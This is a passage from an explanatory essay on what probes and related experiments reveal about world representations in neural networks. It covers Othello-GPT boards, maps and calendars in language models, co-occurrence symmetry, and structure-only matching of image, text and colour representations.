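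Chess has no such symmetry. White's first move can end on any square in the third or fourth row and nowhere else, so a symmetry of the game would have to keep those two rows in place. Apart from leaving every square where it is, only the left-right reflection does this, but it swaps the king's square with the queen's. For example, the king can step to f2 after White moves the pawn on f2, but it can't step to c2, the mirror image of f2, after White moves the pawn there.

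These symmetries affect what we can conclude from a probe. Suppose someone finds a trained Othello-GPT without the key that matches numbers to squares. By studying which moves the network predicts, they could in principle work out the rules and draw the board. But they could number its squares in four ways, and every game would be legal in all four. If they chose the half-turned version, replayed the games on it and trained probes on the resulting boards, the probes would be exactly as accurate as those of Li and colleagues. Their "C5" probe would be Li and colleagues' "F4" probe.

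Li and colleagues don't face this choice because they already know which move label stands for which square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this assignment as a convention that connects the network with the game. The network distinguishes C5 from F4 within a game, and the probe detects what is on each, but the researcher supplies the fact that one of them is C5. In chess, someone who didn't know the assignment could in principle recover it from the games alone, because only one assignment of moves to squares fits them.

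### Does the board help with new tasks?

A successful probe doesn't show what the network would draw on when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an "inductive-bias probe". Despite its name, it tests how a network learns and doesn't read activations.

Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned a trained network, briefly continuing its training on 100 labelled examples, and then had it label other move sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that generalises by board should always give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. They scored each property separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative network.

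They also tried three tasks whose answers depend on the board in a simple way: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs on the edges. The table compares a transformer trained on Othello moves with one that learned each task from random weights.

| Test | Random start | Trained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same label | 0.708 | 0.703 |
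| Different boards, different labels | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edge squares | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Othello training made the transformer no better at giving the same board the same label and worse at separating different boards, although the trained transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Vafa and colleagues also tested four other kinds of network. Training improved their scores for giving the same board the same label but lowered all their scores for separating different boards. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks don't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks.

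That conclusion is too strong, given the last three rows of the table. Training on moves cut the transformer's errors at counting discs from 24.6% to 4.4%, so something it had learned about the board was useful. Passing the random-label test requires more than this. If a network's activations contain both the board and the order of the moves, fine-tuning can use either. The network may then give different labels to two move sequences that reach the same board, even if a probe could read that board perfectly from both.

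The Othello version of the test is also narrow. In a random sample of games, two sequences that contain the same moves in a different order are very likely to lead to the same board, and other pairs are not. A network could therefore score well just by checking which moves the players had made. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders. Their scores therefore cover only early positions from one family of openings, while most other studies of Othello-GPT cover whole games.

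Their test with planets has a clearer result. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. In this test, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies play the part of the board. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun from these quantities as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

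where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces, using 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple predictor that was given the true masses and distances.

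A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, which could make the force impossible to work out from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues largely addressed this problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data for the formula search. Because the masses are constant along an orbit, only the distance was left to vary. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it still didn't lead to Newton's law. Near-perfect prediction of positions is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the quantities a physicist would use to explain them.

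### Grouping by board or by legal moves

Two Othello boards can differ in several discs and still allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues suspected that their networks group such boards together, so they split the score for telling boards apart by whether the two boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves but only 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, the predicted board often had some wrong squares but still allowed the right moves. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

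The training task makes this plausible. Othello-GPT's training score on each turn depends only on its prediction of the next move. A transformer has access to every earlier move on each turn, so it doesn't need to carry a finished board forward as a player does. To predict move 21, it needs only the facts about the board that determine which moves are legal then. If a disc's colour starts to matter at move 30, the network can compute it then.

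The same scores would fit a network that first computes the board and then uses it to compute the legal moves. The layers near its output would mostly contain information about legal moves, which fine-tuning could pick up more easily than the board in the middle layers. To choose between these explanations, we need evidence about what happens inside the network.

Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which they could read off all the legal moves. In the first half of the game, the board could usually be read at an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30, the order was sometimes reversed, and this became more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to find legal moves from simpler clues. It also still uses the board, since editing its internal representation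 of the board in late positions changed its predictions to match, with an average of only 0.112 errors.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a short decision tree to each neuron, a unit that computes one number within a layer. The tree predicts the neuron's output from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. A typical rule might be "this square is empty, the next one along the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine", which makes a move on the empty square legal. In layer 5, such trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7.

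To test the rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that matched one pattern for a given square. Excluding squares near the centre, the model's probability of playing on that square fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 7.9% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore contribute to the behaviour their rules describe, but other parts of the network must also contribute, since the probability didn't fall that far in most positions.

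These results support the idea that the network computes legal moves from the contents of squares. They also show that the computation is piecemeal. Many of these neurons respond to a particular line through particular squares, whereas a person learns one rule about flanking and applies it anywhere on the board.

Chawla and colleagues changed the rules of Othello so that the same moves could produce different boards. In a variant called NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. If Black traps four white discs, all four turn black in ordinary Othello, but the middle two stay white in NoMidFlip. Many move sequences are legal in both games, so the sequence alone no longer determines the position.

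Chawla and colleagues trained one network on a mixture of the two games. Probes trained on one game's boards could edit the other game's boards almost as well as that game's own probes, which suggests that the network represents both games in much the same way. The two representations differed most for squares where the games were most likely to disagree. By the last layer, the probability of disagreement accounted for 95% of the variation across squares in how much the representations differed.

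They traced much of this difference to layer 4, where part of the network adds a signal for squares whose contents differ between the games and almost none for other squares. When they shifted this signal, and the parts of the network that pass it on, towards NoMidFlip, the network switched almost entirely to that game's moves. Such a signal is hard to explain if the network represents only a list of legal moves.

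Another variant, DelFlank, removes trapped discs instead of flipping them and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. Some move sequences fit both DelFlank and ordinary Othello, but only about 19 in 20 million random DelFlank games are still ambiguous after ten moves. On these sequences, probes at layer 5 read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%, so the network mainly represents the likelier board. The board a model recovers thus depends on both which moves are legal and how often each game occurs in training.

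Cao and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether the activations also reflect the rules that take one board to the next. They replaced single moves in legal games with illegal ones of three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing where no disc would flip, and playing a move open only to the opponent. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another identified the kind of move (legal or one of the three violations) with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A list of the player's legal moves would be enough for the first result but not for the second, because it doesn't distinguish the three violations.

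Cao and colleagues also found a sign of illegal moves that requires no labelled examples of them. After an illegal move, the activations tended to change less than usual from one turn to the next. A score based on this change ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. This is better than chance, but the scores for the two kinds of move overlap a great deal. They did not test whether changing the activations would make the network break a particular rule.

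The evidence suggests that networks trained on random games track individual squares and use them to find legal moves, with shortcuts late in the game. Vafa and colleagues' results count against the stronger view that the board is the network's single summary of the game, which it can use for any new task. Networks trained on human games may represent the board less fully. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier study, also led by Vafa, in which a network trained on championship games treated a move as legal after one opening but illegal after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games went on to include illegal moves.

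### Poker and hidden cards

In Othello and chess, the moves determine the whole position. In poker, the other players' cards are hidden, so the most a model can have is a set of probabilities. Let h be what the model has received so far, z a possible state of the whole table, and x the next token. Then

P(x | h) = Σ P(x | z, h) P(z | h),

where the sum runs over all possible states. The last factor, P(z | h), is called a belief state. It says how likely each arrangement of the hidden cards is, given what the model has received.

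In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) looked for internal representations of the game in a small transformer trained on more than two million simulated poker hands. They first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A non-linear probe was about 98% accurate and a linear one about 80%. They then probed for the player's chance of winning when the model received only that player's private cards. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the chances calculated from simulations, so they accounted for about 35% of the variation.

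This is weaker evidence than the Othello results. A hand's rank follows from cards in the input, so a non-linear probe might compute it itself. Both properties were easiest to read in the early layers, where the network has processed the cards least. The chance of winning also depends heavily on the visible cards, so a probe could estimate it fairly well from a network that represents nothing about the opponents' hands. A more direct test would hold the visible cards fixed, vary the opponents' bets, and check whether a probe's probabilities for their hidden cards change as they should.

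## Do internal maps and calendars come from similarity of word use?

City names are as arbitrary as Othello-GPT's move numbers, but they appear in much more varied contexts. Texts that mention Bergen often mention Oslo, Norway and fjords too, so a model could learn that Bergen and Oslo belong together without any direct information about where they are. According to the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) connects this hypothesis with next-token training, which encourages a model to give nearby activations to words that occur in similar contexts. The maps and calendars inside language models show how much structure a model can learn from this kind of similarity.

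### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They ran each name in their datasets of places, people, works and headlines through Meta's Llama-2 models, without training the models further, and trained linear probes to predict location or date from the activation at the name's last token.

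Probes on the largest model did well on held-out names from every dataset except New York City, although Garg found that spelling alone explains part of their success. The probes' R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Non-linear probes were barely better than linear ones.

The scores also changed little when the model received a question about the place's coordinates instead of only the name. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less.

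A probe could score well even if the model had no map and represented only which country each place is in. The probe could learn one latitude and longitude for each country and put every place at its country's centre. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country, state, borough or period left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

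| Dataset | Names | Left out of training | Error, ordinary test | Error, left-out group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | one country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | one state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | one borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | one century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | one decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
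| News headlines | 28,389 | one year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Probes trained without examples from a given century dated the people who died in it almost as well as probes trained with them. Probes trained without a given country usually placed it in the right direction from other countries but at the wrong absolute position. This is evidence against the idea that the model represents only which country a place is in. As Gurnee and Tegmark admit, it doesn't rule out that the model represents overlapping regions that ignore national borders.

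They also looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Holding this neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted when it completed a sentence about when a work appeared. Holding a "space neuron" at zero reduced the probability the model gave to "Europe" as the continent of Mount Etna by a factor of about seven.

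These experiments don't show that the model works anything out from a map or timeline. It can name Etna's continent without knowing any coordinates. When Gurnee and Tegmark held either of two "time neurons" at zero, the model's predictions did get worse, but those most affected were mainly words in song and album titles, and few were dates.

### Weekdays and months in a ring

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. They found the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They then grouped the directions that pointed roughly the same way, and some of the groups contained circles.

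To see whether models use these circles, the researchers asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have well-formed circles without being able to calculate with them.

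For the two better models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map the activation for day number α to the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended mostly on the angle. Phrases can also fall between the days on the circle, with "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" is.

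Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that a slightly newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this instead of rotating a circle, which for adding two days to a weekday would mean a turn of two-sevenths of a revolution.

The evidence comes from transplanting activations between questions. When Feucht and colleagues moved part of an activation from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Transplants from month questions produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. The method also worked on questions the model had got wrong. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, the model had often computed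 30 correctly but failed to convert it to a month. Transplants from addition problems into calendar questions worked too.

The sum appears at layer 18, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. The model uses circles at layer 18, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers and suit ordinary arithmetic. This is compatible with what Engels and colleagues found, because moving August to another point on its circle changes the number that goes into the sum, even if the model never rotates the circle.

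In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) intervened in the same model at layer 28, after the answer's circle has formed. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven answers. When they moved the activations along this curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved them in a straight line between two distant days, the answer skipped the days between.

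Some of this follows from the method, because a curve that passes through the average activation for Tuesday should produce "Tuesday" at that point. But the model's answers have the same geometry even without intervention. When it answers "Friday", it gives most of the remaining probability to nearby days. Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along a matching curve of answer probabilities, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months.

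### Colour from text alone

People explain days and places to each other in words. Colour is a harder case, because a model trained only on text has never had colour as an input. Williams describes a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and others of three such models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The researchers compared the models' activations for colour words with positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system based on how people perceive colour. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant by two different methods.

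Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found a clearer pattern in a newer OpenAI model that turns a piece of text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They gave the model colour names from a survey, leaving out pale and dull colours and names borrowed from things such as fruit. The remaining colours formed a loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. This matches how people arrange hues rather than the order of wavelengths, which runs in a line with red and violet at opposite ends.

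The models seem to have picked up, from what people wrote, some of the pattern of similarities that Carnap thought people could communicate.

### Twelve months and a table of similarities

The circle of months can arise from counting which words occur near each other. Suppose the similarity between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, for example 6 minus the distance in months. January then has a similarity of 6 with itself, 5 with February and December, and 0 with July. The 12-by-12 table of these similarities is circulant, which means that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front.

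We want to give each month a vector (a list of coordinates) so that the vectors' dot products match the table. To get the dot product of two vectors, we multiply their matching coordinates and add the results. The standard method uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one for each month, that only gets rescaled when we multiply it by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the table.

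Number the months from 0 to 11 and write c(k) for the similarity of two months that are k months apart. To multiply row i of the table by the list cos(30° × j), we add up

c(k) × cos(30° × (i + k))

for k from −5 to 6. Since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, each term has a cosine part and a sine part. The sine parts for k and −k cancel, because c(k) = c(−k), and the sine is zero for k = 6. What remains is

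λ × cos(30° × i), where λ = Σ c(k) cos(30° × k) ≈ 14.9.

So the list of cosines is an eigenvector, and the matching list of sines is another with the same eigenvalue. If we use the two lists as coordinates, month i is at an angle of 30° × i on a circle, so the twelve months are evenly spaced around it in order.

The table also has a constant eigenvector, which has the same value for every month and so doesn't help to tell them apart. After the circle, the next largest eigenvalue is only 2. The constant and the circle together reproduce the original similarities quite well:

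| Months apart | Similarity | Constant plus circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5.49 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.51 |

The circle accounts for 83% of the differences between months, and the other eigenvectors account for the rest. The argument works for any circulant table of this kind, but the circle accounts for the largest share only if similarity falls with distance in a suitable way. For example, if January were much more like July than like April, the largest share could belong to another pair of eigenvectors, which would put January and July at the same point.

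### Counting words in Wikipedia

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, tested this explanation on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. For each pair of words i and j, they calculated

M = (P<sub>ij</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>) / ½(P<sub>ij</sub> + P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>),

where P<sub>ij</sub> measures how often the two words occur within 16 words of each other, and P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub> is what chance alone would give. M is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 for words that do so twice as often. Older programs such as word2vec, which give each word a single fixed vector, approximately choose the vectors so that their dot products match M.

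The months nearly satisfied the assumption in our example. M depended mainly on the interval between two months, and it fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. Karkada and colleagues used this pattern to derive the shape the vectors should have. Their prediction agreed with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with activations in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B.

Years follow the same principle but don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve, which also appears in both kinds of model. The word vectors for years have small kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia contains so much text about those years that the interval between two years no longer determines how often they occur together.

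Maps have two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the similarity of two US states falls exponentially with the distance between them, and calculated the leading eigenvectors of the resulting similarity matrix. These eigenvectors change gradually across the country, and the team found similar patterns in word vectors and in two Gemma models. But they had to leave out Gemma 2's strongest pattern because it mainly picked out states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia.

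Gradual patterns like these also explain why linear probes can find coordinates. Each pattern is a wave across the map or along the timeline, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, more closely as waves are added. A probe can therefore recover latitude even if no single direction in the model stands for latitude.

Researchers had made rough maps from word counts long before large language models. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2009 study by Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan that recovered the approximate relative positions of cities from text. They point out that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, whereas their own data contain tens of thousands of places. The earlier work shows that a map could come from word counts, but not that simple counts can match Llama-2's accuracy.

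### A calendar without pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues found that the word vectors for months still formed a circle in the right order after they removed information about which months occur together, by setting M to 0 for every pair of months. They had excluded May because it is also a verb.

The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. December and January can be alike because they occur with the same words, even if they never occur together. In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, and could still recover the circle. They could not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

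The proposed explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how often each seasonal word appears. If two words depend on the time of year but are otherwise independent, how often they occur together depends only on how far apart their seasons are. The co-occurrence table for the whole seasonal vocabulary is then circulant, and the 144 entries for pairs of months are too few to change its leading eigenvectors much.

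### How far apart are two years?

Having points in the right order is less than having the right distances between them. Modell and colleagues asked when the distance along a curve of activations matches the distance between the things it represents. Scale every activation to length 1, and let s be the dot product of two activations x and y. The squared distance between them is then

|x − y|² = 2 − 2s.

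Suppose that for nearby values s depends only on the squared distance d² between the things themselves, so that s = g(d²) for a smooth function g that starts at 1 and decreases. For small d, s is about 1 + g′(0)d², so

|x − y| ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d.

Short distances along the curve are therefore proportional to short intervals in the calendar. Long distances are sums of short ones, so they are proportional to long intervals too, even when the curve bends through many dimensions.

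Modell and colleagues tested this on the 365 dates of the year in the OpenAI model, and the two distances had a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker. In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than early ones. The distances fitted well only after the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

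*The Other Mind* (2025) found signs of logarithmic distance in newer Llama 3 models as well. In the later layers of some larger Llama and Qwen models, it also found traces of spelling, measured by the number of character changes needed to turn one year into another.

A logarithmic scale conflicts with the simplest version of Karkada and colleagues' theory, in which only the interval between two years matters. The difference may come from the texts, the models or the ways of measuring distance. But a timeline would probably stretch near the present only if something about how people write, or how models learn from their writing, made recent years easier to tell apart.

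### Quasi-analysis with word counts

These derivations resemble Carnap's quasi-analysis, which also starts from a relation and derives qualities from it. Carnap's basic relation depends on one person's memory, whereas these derivations use how much more often than chance two words occur together, counted across the work of many writers. The program derives each month's position in the year from these counts, without being given it in advance.

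The circle of months has the same limitation as Carnap's colours. Rotating it by any number of months or reversing it leaves the similarities between months unchanged, so the similarities alone allow 24 ways to attach the names. We can tell which is correct because we already know which vector belongs to each month's name.

Goodman's companionship problem, in which one quality never occurs without another, can also arise here. In texts about the northern hemisphere, the months near January are the cold ones, so a probe for temperature and a probe for closeness to January would find almost the same direction. We could not tell from the month names alone which of the two the model represents. Texts about Australia, where January is hot, would help to separate them.

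Imperfect community, in which things are alike in pairs but have nothing in common as a group, can survive even when similarity comes in degrees. Ignore capital letters and consider two groups of ambiguous words:

- "jordan" (countries, basketball), "bulls" (basketball, farm animals) and "turkey" (countries, farm animals)
- "bass" (music, fish), "organ" (music, anatomy) and "record" (music, sport)

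Suppose that similarity is the number of topics two words share. In both groups, each word has a similarity of 2 with itself and 1 with each of the others, so the two similarity tables are identical. The leading eigenvector gives all three words in each group the same value, as if all three shared a topic, but only the musical words do.

Other words can separate the groups. The word "guitar" is similar to all three musical words, while "amman", the capital of Jordan, is similar to "jordan" and "turkey" but not to "bulls". A large vocabulary therefore makes the problem less serious than it was for Carnap, provided it contains enough words that relate to only one of the topics.

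A transformer has a further advantage because it can use information about groups of words larger than pairs. It predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, so it can learn that "bass", "organ" and "record" together suggest music, while "jordan", "bulls" and "turkey" together suggest nothing in particular. Leitgeb repaired Carnap's system by adding this kind of information.

Context also helps with ambiguous words. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 the month names on their own, "May" stayed out of place at every layer. When they put "The month of the year is" in front of each name, "May" moved towards its proper place on the circle over successive layers. Fixed word vectors can't do this, because they give "May" one position for all its uses.

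Word order matters as well. Karkada and colleagues counted the words on both sides of each word without regard to which came first, much as Carnap dropped the direction of remembered similarity. But a model that predicts the next token can learn that "April, May" is followed by "June", not "March". It can also learn from sentences that say one town lies west of another, while plain counts ignore which town is named first. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) tested whether a language model could build a map from such local information. A probe predicted the coordinates of held-out places from the model's last layer with a high R². However, the probe was non-linear, so it may have computed part of the map itself.

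### By-product or way of learning?

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that the maps are a by-product of text statistics. It uses fixed word vectors from Wikipedia as a baseline for claims about space and time in language models. If these simple vectors already contain a place's location, finding the location in Llama-2 is not evidence that Llama-2 has a more sophisticated model of geography. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the information comes from texts that state it outright, for places such as the Statue of Liberty, whose coordinates are easy to find in print.

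The other conclusion is that the models learned the map from text statistics. Words for neighbouring places occur together because people visit, trade with and fight their neighbours, and then write about it. If Norway were next to Peru, their names would appear together more often. Counts of how often words occur together therefore carry information about the distances between places, and a model that compresses these counts into a few smooth patterns recovers some of that information.

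These conclusions are compatible, because one is about how much the model had to do and the other is about where the information came from. The by-product view is right that a map in the activations is weak evidence of geographical reasoning. GPT-2 has an internal calendar but can't calculate with it, and Llama-3.1-8B does calendar sums with ordinary addition. But a map can be accurate whatever its origin, just as a cartographer who worked only from travellers' reports could draw a good one.

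For text models, then, the similarity account explains more than structure alone does. Karkada and colleagues' theory starts from a particular relation, how often words occur together in text, and makes predictions that could have failed, as they did for number words. Where text and the world differ, as they do around the world wars, the geometry matches the text. Gurnee and Tegmark also cite a 2012 study in which Louwerse and Nick Benesh recovered the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. Word counts can thus produce a map of a place that doesn't exist, so the fact that a map can be derived from text doesn't by itself show whether it is about the world.

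## Can two representations be matched by structure alone?

The dots on Carnap's railway map had no names, but a reader could name them by comparing the map with a second, labeled one. Researchers can run a similar experiment on neural networks. They take two representations of the same things, such as an image model's activations for photographs of ten kinds of object and a text model's activations for the ten names, and hide which kind goes with which name. A program then has to match them using only the distances within each representation. The program starts with no correct pairs, so if it succeeds, each item's place in the pattern of distances was enough to identify it.

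### Searching through the matchings

Let D(i, j) be the distance between items i and j in one representation, and D′ the distances in the other. A matching π pairs each item i with an item π(i) in the other representation. We can score it by adding up

(D(i, j) − D′(π(i), π(j)))²

over all pairs of items. The sum is 0 if the matching preserves every distance, and the program looks for the matching with the lowest sum.

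There are n! matchings of n items, which is 24 for four items, 3,628,800 for ten and about 10¹⁴⁴ for 93. A computer can check them all for ten items but not for 93, so it has to search. Many programs make the search easier by splitting items. They let Γ(i, k) be the share of item i that goes to item k, and minimise

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l).

The lowest possible value is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the two representations. A search can get stuck at a matching that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists.

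Even a perfect search can't always find the correct matching. For example, there are 24 ways to match the corners of a 3-by-4 rectangle to an unlabelled copy of them. The six distances between corners are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Four matchings preserve them all: the correct one, two reflections and a half-turn. The other 20 score at least 4. The distances therefore can't distinguish the correct matching from the reflections and the half-turn. If we add a fifth point on a long side, 1 unit from a corner, only the correct matching scores 0.

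Real representations are never exact copies, and small errors can make a wrong matching look best. Suppose that in the second rectangle the sides of length 4 shrink to 3.4 and the sides of length 3 grow to 3.6. The correct matching scores about 1.4, but a matching that swaps the long and short sides gets a better score of about 0.6. Yet when the corners are paired correctly, the distances in the two rectangles have a correlation of 0.80.

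### Alignment learned from labelled pairs

In many studies, researchers make the task easier by supplying some of the correct pairs. A common method, Procrustes analysis, finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings the first member of each pair closest to its partner. The researchers then apply the same rotation to new items and check whether they land near their partners. A rotation doesn't change the distances between items, so this can work only if the two representations have roughly the same shape. But the method uses the supplied pairs to find the rotation, so success doesn't mean that shape alone determines the matching.

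Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, used this method on fourteen image models and fourteen language models. They represented each concept by its average activation over many photographs, and each word by its average activation over sentences from Wikipedia. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest, with 79,059 candidate words and phrases. For the best pairs of models, a correct name was among the 100 nearest candidates about 64% of the time, compared with 0.15% by chance. An alignment based only on word length and frequency reached 0.6%. Larger language models did better. The match is still fairly coarse, because 100 neighbours cover a broad class of meanings. A correct name was among the nearest ten for at most about one concept in five.

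Li and colleagues applied the same method to language models and brain scans of eight people reading Harry Potter. The scans recorded blood flow, and the task was to identify which of 1,291 words a person was reading. With the best models, the right word was among the ten nearest about 25% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance and 6.4% for fastText, an older program that gives each word one fixed vector.

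Some of this success may come from context. Brain scans are too slow to separate one word from the next, so the researchers averaged the scans from the seconds around each word. They also took the models' activations from the same sentences the people had read. Words close together in the story therefore share much of their context in both representations, which could help the method match even words it was not fitted on.

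### Ninety-three colours without names

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues tried the harder task with colours. They had 426 people with typical colour vision rate pairs of colours by how different the two looked, on a scale from 0 to 7, and averaged the ratings. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, identifying each colour by its hex code, which lists its amounts of red, green and blue. A program searched 500 times for a low-scoring matching between the people's ratings and each model's. The researchers used the colours' identities only at the end, to count the correct matches.

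For comparison, they also tried ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness and two standard formulas for colour difference. One formula uses the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), and the other (LAB) is designed to approximate human perception.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
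| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get about one colour in 93 right, or 1.1%. The correlations for GPT-4 and LAB are similar, but the program matched 85 colours correctly for GPT-4 and only four for LAB. As with the distorted rectangle, another matching can score better even when the correct one has a fairly high correlation. Colours may be especially prone to this because hues form a loop, which can be rotated or reversed much like the circle of months.

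The poor result for RGB suggests that GPT-4 was doing more than comparing the numbers in the codes. But the researchers had access only to the ratings GPT-4 wrote out, not to its activations. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could reproduce the pattern of human judgements, but not that it stores colours in that pattern.

### Objects in photographs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched photographs with words. For each class of object, such as cats or aeroplanes, they averaged an image model's activations for the photographs and a language model's activations for several phrases naming the class. With ten classes, most image models did better than the 10% expected by chance. DINOv2, the best type of model, reached 80% on one set of photographs and 100% on another. It learns from images without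 captions or labels, so its success can't come from having seen the words.

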